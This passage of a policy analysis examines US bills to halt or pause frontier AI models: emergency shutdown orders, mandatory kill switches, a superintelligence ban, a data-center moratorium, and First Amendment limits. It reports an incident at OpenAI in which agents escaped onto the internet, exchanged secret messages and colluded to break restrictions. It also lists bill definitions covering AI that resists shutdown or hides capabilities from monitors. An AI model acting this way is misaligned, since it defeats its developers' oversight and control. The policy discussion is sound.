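The clause addresses a legitimate complaint about the June shutdown, for which the administration gave no reason at the time. Rep. Jay Obernolte said in a statement from his office that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". If the bill had been law in June and the government had believed that Fable 5 could soon cause a billion-dollar cyberattack, it would have needed a section 8 order to stop the model, with a stated basis and a hearing.

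But the clause would not have applied if the government had mainly worried that foreign competitors would learn from the model. The government could still have used export controls then, without the hearing or the 45-day limit. Officials would therefore have more freedom when the danger was less serious, and a reason to describe a catastrophic risk as something milder. The clause covers any action based "in substantial part" on an imminent catastrophic risk, so courts could question the official explanation, though that would take time and evidence.

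The clause could also take away powers the government might need. A president can now use emergency economic powers against some foreign threats, but the clause would probably bar their use to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. If the commerce secretary was slow or unwilling to act, no other agency could step in. Sponsors could keep the procedure and reduce this risk by letting the president use other powers for a few days while the secretary prepares an order.

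### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would instead give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

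It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices, but only if the developer or operator offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Homeland Security would update these definitions every year and, unlike the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, could lower the thresholds.

These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as also requiring the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. The bill's text is weaker and only requires Homeland Security to consider graduated measures, including throttling. Such measures would be useful because, if a hospital or power company depends on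 a model, an order to slow it down or switch to an earlier version could do much less damage than a sudden shutdown. The FRONTIER Act also allows partial orders, but does not require companies to build the controls in advance.

Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by a system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, far below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. An incident also qualifies if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or conceals a capability from a monitoring system, even if no one is hurt. The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include fairly ordinary malfunctions, although the response has to be proportionate.

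However, the government would have to wait for something to go wrong. If testers found that a model could design a virus but nobody had yet used it to do so, Homeland Security could not act on that finding alone. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's July break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so the company could have argued the incident was exempt. The government would have replied that a test is no longer controlled once the model gets out. The sponsors could settle this by limiting the exemption to events that stay inside the test environment.

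An order under this bill has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if Homeland Security doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. But the company can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a second, final order. The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion over 90 days.

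The two bills conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would block a Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophic risk, because the Kill Switch Act never mentions section 8. A combined bill could take the required shutdown controls from one and the order procedure from the other. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among ideas with emerging bipartisan support.

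### The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft

Senators negotiated their own draft in 2026, and the main participants were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the text by September 10, but that the negotiators had not released it. No public version appears to have followed, so outsiders know about the draft mainly from aides and lobbyists who described it while it was still changing.

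The draft would give developers of the most capable models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Courts usually apply such a duty after an accident, when they decide whether someone took reasonable precautions. The negotiators were considering an earlier check, in which the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

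Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", and the effect of the duty depends heavily on that. If the law did not define the term further, a company could follow its own judgment until an auditor or a judge disagreed. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, posted by ARI (2026).

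Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, with federal courts involved, but they had not settled how this would work. If the government could issue the order itself, the model would stay off the market while the company sued to overturn it. If the government had to persuade a judge first, the company could release the model in the meantime unless the judge granted a temporary order, which can take hours or days.

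Under the draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress, only the Commerce Department could act to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, saying that an independent evaluator's assessment would back up the request. The judge would then have more than the government's word to rely on, but a developer could gain time if its evaluator was slow or mistaken.

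The Senate talks quickly lost momentum. On September 10 the senators looked like they might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed over how far it should go. Cruz had publicly described the aim as addressing biological and nuclear threats, which would leave out the hacking and loss of control that alarmed Sanders. On September 14 Trump said that existing powers were adequate. But *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reported that Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" against new guardrails.

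The talks were at a standstill by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. Punchbowl reported, according to Newsquawk (2026), that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. In November Cruz was talking about the next Congress instead, and hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Cruz and Thune will be in the minority in that Congress, so Democrats can start from this draft or write a stronger one, but they will still need some Republican votes.

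### Is "imminent" too high a bar?

If a law requires officials to prove that a disaster is imminent, they might have to wait until it is too late to prevent it. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs had disclosed involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. If those incidents didn't meet the law's test, the government might never use its power to stop a model before a catastrophe.

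The FRONTIER Act's wording is less strict than this suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk must be present, but the harm itself could be months away. If a model already on sale can guide an amateur through making a virus, the government could argue that the risk is present even if nobody is known to have tried. Likewise, the secretary could have used OpenAI's July break-in as evidence that the model was capable of an attack costing $1 billion, even if the break-in itself fell short of that threshold.

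A judge or a cautious secretary might still give some weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent". The sponsors could prevent this by stating in the definition that the harm need not be close in time. They could also set a lower bar for orders that only stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall published copies. Section 8 binds the developer and anyone who knowingly works with it to get around the order, but not an unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights.

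Amodei's proposed test, that the risk to the public be "unacceptable", drops the word altogether. This would let the government act earlier, but would give companies and judges much less to measure the government's decision against.

### Could one official abuse the power?

A commerce secretary could use an emergency order to punish a company that had annoyed the president, or to help its rival. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the secretary alone. The secretary must consult the under secretary, whom the secretary appoints, but doesn't need the under secretary's agreement. The act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for one, so a secretary could avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

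The procedure protects the company against a long suspension by letting it see the evidence, have a hearing, and challenge a final order in court. Congress receives a copy of every order, including provisional ones, within three days. Under these rules, the administration could not have shut down a model on this ground for 18 days in June without telling the company why.

The protection is weakest in the first 45 days. During that time, no court can review whether the evidence supports a provisional order, and the secretary doesn't have to publish the order. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law and to the secretary's authority, but it probably doesn't cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation. Losing a new model for 45 days could erase much of a company's lead over competitors, even if the secretary then dropped the case. Congress could let the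 secretary act at once but require a judge to confirm the order within, say, 14 days. That would keep the speed of the FRONTIER Act and add the outside check that Anthropic wants.

The Kill Switch Act gives companies better access to the courts, and its requirement of an actual incident makes it harder for the government to invent a pretext. Homeland Security must also consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. But an order could last indefinitely, and the bill does not specify who bears the burden of proof when a company asks for reconsideration. A 45-day limit would fix much of this. The Senate draft's safeguards depend on the role of the courts, which the negotiators left open.

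An official can also misuse the power by refusing to use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO sends its referral to the secretary only "for consideration", and the secretary has no duty to reply. Until January 2029 the secretary will serve a president who opposes slowing AI down, and the exclusivity clause would keep other agencies from acting in the secretary's place. The secretary's reports to Congress must list the orders issued but not the referrals ignored. The Senate could require the secretary to answer every referral in writing within five days and send a copy to the Commerce Committee. A secretary who decided to leave a dangerous model on the market would then have to explain why to senators who could question the decision.

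## How could a law ban or pause development?

An emergency order stops one model after an official finds a specific danger in it. Congress could also stop a whole class of models without finding anything wrong with a particular company, either by forbidding developers to build them or by cutting off something developers need, such as new data centers. Sanders has introduced a bill of each kind.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

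Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced this bill on September 3, 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. Both bills will lapse on January 3, but Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, another sponsor, wants Democrats to put the proposals at the top of their agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

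The Sanders bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, and only a later act of Congress could lift the ban. A temporary pause would cover "advanced" AI systems, meaning those that took at least 10^25 operations to train. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

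During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts a finished model), or deploy one they had not yet released. They could keep selling models already on the market. But the pause, read literally, would stop them from retraining those models to fix safety flaws, so the bill needs a clear exception for repairs.

The threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and the model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would cover models more than two years old. A university that fine-tuned its downloaded copy could be breaking the law. The new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, which could solve this problem, but the initial threshold would apply until the first adjustment.

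Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports. The bill would then work much like the drug law, with the advantages and delays of licensing.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action to dissolve the company permanently. A company could not absorb this penalty as it might a fine worth a few days' revenue. But a government might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models hospitals and banks rely on, so the threat would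 be more believable if the bill also set smaller penalties for smaller breaches.

The bill would also make it US policy to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The domestic pause would take effect even if other countries had not agreed.

### Which models count as superintelligence?

The sponsors narrowed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. The September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in "a broad range" of fields, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. According to Stan, the introduced text covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors' September 23 release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create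 New Federal Agency*, also uses the terms "exceeds" and "most domains". A system also qualifies, whatever its general abilities, if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

In November, the law firm Crowell & Moring gave a different account, writing that the bill defines superintelligence by abilities such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. Those abilities closely resemble the bill's separate list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, that list includes the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The bill also bans systems with these characteristics, so the firm probably mistook this list for the definition of superintelligence.

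OpenAI's Astra shows how much the wording matters. OpenAI released the model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Suppose that a regulator tested Astra on 100 kinds of mental work and found it better than professionals at 45, equal to them at 20 and worse at 35. Suppose also that it beat the average adult at 80. (These numbers are invented.)

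| Wording | Compared with | Kinds of work that count | Illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" (September 3 summary) | Professionals | 65 | Probably |
| "Exceeds" across "most domains" (introduced bill) | Professionals | 45 | No |
| "Exceeds" across "most domains" (introduced bill) | The average adult | 80 | Yes |

"Human cognitive performance" could mean either comparison. Sanders described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human", and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses the word for a system that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Astra would be legal in this example under either definition, but an engineer facing 20 years in prison would want the definition written into the statute.

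Counting domains is also hard. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that intelligence is not a single quantity. Even the most capable systems should therefore fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, and an excellent score on one kind of test is weak evidence of other abilities. A company could defend its model by citing these failures, even if the government cited high scores. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by requiring the department to publish the domains, the tests and the human comparison group before the criminal penalties applied.

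The ban on precursor characteristics threatens Astra more than the ban on superintelligence does. OpenAI said that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. And if the capacity to deceive humans is enough, the ban would cover nearly every current chatbot. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to repair some of these models rather than withdraw them. Still, a court could find that selling Astra was illegal even though it was nowhere near superintelligence.

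Representative Ro Khanna of California, who co-sponsored the bill, plans a narrower one that would temporarily ban "recursive" AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring describes the target as models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, and says the ban would last until federal safeguards were in place. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. A rule on self-improvement wouldn't require comparing a model with humans. But leading models can already write and refine their own software, so drafters would have to specify how much of the work a model must do without people before the ban applies.

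### Limiting data centers instead

Frontier developers need enormous numbers of chips, and the data centers that house them are hard to hide. Sanders's other bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop companies from building more data centers. Sanders introduced it as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that lawmakers said the halt would give them time to write strong federal rules for AI.

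The moratorium would begin on the day of enactment and stop the construction of new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones, including projects already under way. It would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has certain kinds of liquid cooling. The largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts or more, so the bill would also cover much smaller ones.

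Existing data centers could keep running under the moratorium, so a company could train its next model on the chips it already had and would be limited only when it needed more. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so replacing old chips with faster ones might be illegal. The moratorium would also restrict companies that only want to run today's models for more customers, which makes it an imprecise way to slow frontier development. Its advantage is that inspectors can check compliance by visiting building sites, and nobody has to define superintelligence.

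The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a long list of conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies.
- Affected communities can reject a data center, and those that go ahead create union jobs.

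One of these laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over. Only this requirement would have much legal force, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later Congress could end the moratorium in a single sentence and ignore every other condition. Until it did, companies that wanted to build would have a strong reason to accept a release rule in exchange for an end to the moratorium.

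The export provision would require the commerce secretary to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Probably no country would qualify at first, so the ban would cover Britain and Japan as well as China. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says the sponsors want to stop a global race to build dangerous AI. But the export ban would not end with the moratorium, so American companies could resume building at home while their foreign customers still waited for their own legislatures to act.

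Voters may like the moratorium for reasons that have little to do with frontier AI. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters passed dozens of local measures to restrict data centers in November, mainly out of concern about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A senator could satisfy many of those voters with rules on electricity prices, without regulating the pace of AI.

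### How a pause ends

A pause can end on a set date, when an agency acts, or when Congress acts, and that choice determines who benefits from delay.

| The pause ends | Example | If nobody acts | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a date | A six-month pause | Development resumes, with or without rules | Developers that want no rules |
| When an agency acts | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The pause continues | Opponents of AI, and companies with strong models already on sale |
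| When Congress acts | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | The halt continues | Opponents of data centers, and the owners of existing ones |

In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. If the president signed a six-month pause into law on March 1, 2027, it would expire on September 1 even if the regulator had not written any rules. Companies could use the time to prepare their next training runs and contest every draft rule until the pause expired. To extend the pause, supporters would have to pass a new law, which would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

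Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, development would stay paused until the new department was ready, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, but Republican senators resisted its structure and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. If the new department took as long to get a confirmed secretary, a pause that began in March 2027 could last until 2030. Meanwhile, a company with the best model on the market would face less competition, because rivals could not release a better one.

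The "fully staffed" condition could be manipulated to lengthen or shorten the pause. The Senate would have to confirm the secretary, so a majority that liked the pause could prolong it by never holding the vote. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by installing an acting secretary, declaring a small department fully staffed and issuing a few pages of weak rules. The sponsors could make both tactics harder by setting a minimum number of technical staff and listing the rules the department must finish.

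The filibuster usually lets 41 senators block new regulation, but if the data center bill became law, 41 senators could keep its moratorium in place by blocking any bill to end it. A president could also veto such a bill. The longer the moratorium lasted, the more owners of existing data centers could charge for scarce computing power, so some large technology companies might not mind if it continued.

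A sponsor could combine these designs in a pause that lasts until the department finishes its rules, but no more than 18 months. If the rules were not finished by then, temporary standards written into the law would apply. The time limit would prevent opponents of AI from making the pause permanent by keeping the department short of staff, and the temporary standards would prevent developers from escaping regulation by stalling.

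### Would a pause be worth its cost?

The sponsors' best evidence is a July incident at OpenAI. More than 1,000 of the company's AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It is hard to argue that such a company is ready to control a much more capable system. Altman came close to conceding this when he said "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", as Common Dreams reported.

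Some scientists think AI poses a far greater danger than hacking. The findings in the data center bill quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. They also cite a call by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The prohibition in the Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, is permanent. Several employees of AI companies endorsed that bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who told the Associated Press that an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path. These estimates are judgments rather than measurements, but even if Hinton's 10 percent were ten times too high, the remaining 1 percent chance of extinction would justify a very expensive precaution.

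Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". In a statement from ITIF (2026), he argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and has also spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. That partly answers the objection, since many specialized scientific models fall far below 10^25 operations and researchers could keep using the general models already on sale. But they would have to wait for better ones, and the harm from waiting depends on the length of the pause, which the bill does not specify.

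People who share the sponsors' fears have doubts too. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Others say that talk of apocalypse hypes the industry and distracts from the harm AI does now. Sanders said on a press call that it was better to be called an alarmist than to be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That is a fair reply to the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't show that a pause would work better than mandatory testing or emergency orders.

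Some in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Earlier in 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would support slowing down if other countries did the same. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union and the United States could do something similar now. Congress could write the industry's condition into the bill, so that the pause began only when China accepted a comparable one. But the president conducts the negotiations, so a president who opposed a pause could prevent it by never reaching a deal.

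## Does the Constitution let Congress slow AI releases?

Most of the designs now before Congress are probably constitutional. Congress can act only under a power that the Constitution gives it, and its power over commerce easily covers the sale of a model. It is less clear whether a law that delays a release restricts free speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a model, its weights or its output counts as speech, so sponsors have to draft their bills knowing that a court might decide it does.

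### The power to regulate commerce

Article I lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and "among the several States". Under *United States v. Lopez* (1995), that power covers the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move in it, and activities that substantially affect it. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools in that case because carrying a gun to school was not an economic activity and the statute did not require prosecutors to show any link to commerce. Congress then rewrote the ban to cover guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it, and appeals courts have upheld that version.

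*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) went the other way. A Californian grew marijuana at home for medical use, as state law allowed. The Court held that Congress could forbid this even though she sold nothing, because many such growers together would affect the national market. Then in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices agreed that the commerce power does not let Congress make people buy health insurance. Congress can regulate what people are already doing, but it cannot order them into a market. (The Court upheld the insurance requirement as a tax.)

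Congress's authority is clearest over the sale of access to a model. A customer in Ohio who pays a company in California to use one is engaging in interstate commerce on any reading of the Commerce Clause.

Even when a company publishes its weights for free, the files cross state lines over the internet, which courts treat as a channel of interstate commerce. Free models also take customers from paid ones, so *Raich* would support regulating them too.

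Training and internal use can take place inside one company, perhaps inside one building. The government would rely on *Raich* here, and it would have a better case than it had against the marijuana grower, because frontier training is plainly economic. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours:

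10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 6.9 × 10^7 hours, or about $139 million

Frontier models cost too much to train as a hobby. A student training a small model at home would have a better argument that Congress lacks the power to regulate the work, but the compute thresholds exclude models that small.

*NFIB* should not be much of an obstacle either, because a pace rule would make companies wait or stop without requiring anyone to build a model. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would require developers to join a testing program, but only those that have already chosen to enter the business.

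Sponsors tie their bills to interstate commerce to keep them within Congress's power. S. 2938 forbids deploying a covered system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" without complying. The FRONTIER Act covers a developer only if it is "operating in" such commerce, and a model only if it is "made available or used" there. This wording protects the act from a *Lopez* challenge, but it may also open a loophole. Section 8 is supposed to let the government stop development, but a company could argue that the act doesn't cover a model still in training because nobody has yet made it available or used it in commerce. The sponsors could write "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce" instead. The Supreme Court reads "affecting" as a sign that Congress means to use its full commerce power.

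### The argument that a model is speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging "the freedom of speech". A developer could argue that this protects its code, its weights or its model's output.

Code has the longest record in court. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program that federal export rules barred him from publishing online without a license. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It held that source code, the version programmers read and write, is expressive, and that the licensing rule gave officials too much discretion. The *Bernstein* opinion is well known but is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did.

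Two other appeals courts did leave precedents. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), about a law professor who wanted to post encryption code, the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected but said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit called the program speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not the information it conveyed to readers.

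Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because people don't read the numbers in a model to learn what its developer thinks. They do expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with one another. The free-speech group FIRE disagrees about the finished model, arguing in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers make protected expressive choices when they select training data and fine-tune a model. That argument has some force when a developer decides how its chatbot should discuss abortion, but much less when the government only wants to know whether the model can break into a power grid.

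Output looks most like speech because it is usually words. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms remove posts. It said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards, but it left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the answer might change if a company leaves the judgment to an AI. A chatbot's answers reflect both its developer's choices and things the developer never foresaw, so lawyers could cite *Moody* both for and against treating those answers as the developer's speech.

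Customers also have First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, regardless of its authors' rights. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that users produce with a model as the users' own speech, without treating the model as a speaker.

### When a license becomes a prior restraint

If releasing a model is speech, a law that requires approval before release looks like a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security.

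Courts are more tolerant of permit systems that don't depend on a speaker's message, such as permits for rallies in a park. These systems must still set clear standards and allow review in court, and the Supreme Court has struck down a permit law that left the decision to an official's unguided discretion. For film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) also requires the censor to decide within a short, fixed time and a court to then rule promptly.

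An AI license modeled on aircraft certification, with no deadline, would therefore be risky. So would Amodei's test of "unacceptable" risk, unless the law defined "unacceptable." Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably allow a licensing system for models. They are much less confident that courts would allow the government to classify AI research papers as secret, which they call a classic prior restraint. Congress can avoid that dispute by regulating models but not papers.

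### The reply, and how intermediate scrutiny works

The government would answer that a pace rule regulates what a product can do. A model that breaks into a hospital's network is carrying out an attack, and running on language doesn't make that attack speech. *Corley* supports this argument well. A court that fully agreed might not apply the First Amendment at all.

A more cautious court would assume that the amendment applies and then decide how strictly to review the law. If the law turns on the content of speech, the court uses strict scrutiny. The government must then show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses. If the law burdens speech only as a side effect, the court uses intermediate scrutiny, which comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the case of a man who burned his draft card in protest. Suppose Congress required a 60-day wait before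 the release of any model above 10^26 operations, so that the government could test its hacking ability. The court would ask four things:

1. **Does Congress have the power to pass the law?** The commerce power covers it.
2. **Does the law serve an important interest?** Preventing large cyberattacks would qualify. The government needs evidence that the danger is real, and the July break-in by OpenAI's models supplies some.
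3. **Is that interest unrelated to suppressing expression?** Yes, if the test measures hacking and ignores the model's opinions.
4. **Does the law burden substantially more speech than necessary?** The government needn't choose the mildest possible rule, but it must explain why a milder one would work less well.

A company would fight hardest over the fourth question, arguing that 60 days is too long for a harmless model and that voluntary testing is enough. The government could reply that companies can skip a voluntary test. The government's case would be stronger if the law let testers clear a harmless model early. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also helps, because it excludes information already available to the public in similar form.

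Biological weapons make the third question harder because a model may help someone build a virus entirely through explanation, which is speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court reviewed a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups. It applied a stricter standard than intermediate scrutiny because the ban depended on what people said, but upheld the ban, largely out of deference to the government on national security. A virus test could survive for the same reason, but it is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than a hacking test. Sponsors should put the two tests in separate provisions and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other.

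### What courts have said about AI so far

No court appears to have ruled on a law that delays the release of a frontier model. The closest decisions from 2025 and 2026 concern chatbots, altered images and disclosure rules, and most are early rulings by trial judges.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", Courthouse News reported. But she left the question open and let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to the Free Speech Center. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) asked for a quick appeal, arguing that Conway had relied too heavily on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*. The parties have since settled, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, so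 no higher court will review the ruling.

Judges have protected speech when a law targets a political message. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled for a Montana political committee that had used AI to alter pictures of candidates. The state's law treated equally deceptive images differently depending on whether they attacked or promoted a candidate, according to Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. A release rule that tested models for political bias would risk the same result. In another case, Musk's company xAI challenged a Minnesota law against apps that create nude images of people. The judge refused to block the law because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and did not rule on the speech claim, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026).

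The disclosure cases matter more for the bills in Congress, because several of those bills would make companies publish information about their models. xAI also sued over a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets intermediate scrutiny, but that he warned xAI might still win later. At a hearing on November 18, a Ninth Circuit panel seemed skeptical of xAI's case, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026).

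Nine days earlier, the same court had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. It let the state require companies to report their own emissions, which are facts, but found that the state probably could not make them predict their climate-related financial risks, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The court applied strict scrutiny to those predictions because they involve subjective judgment. A frontier developer could make the same objection to publishing its opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe, but it would have a weaker objection to reporting test scores. The company would not have to make any statement if government testers examined the model and wrote the risk assessment themselves.

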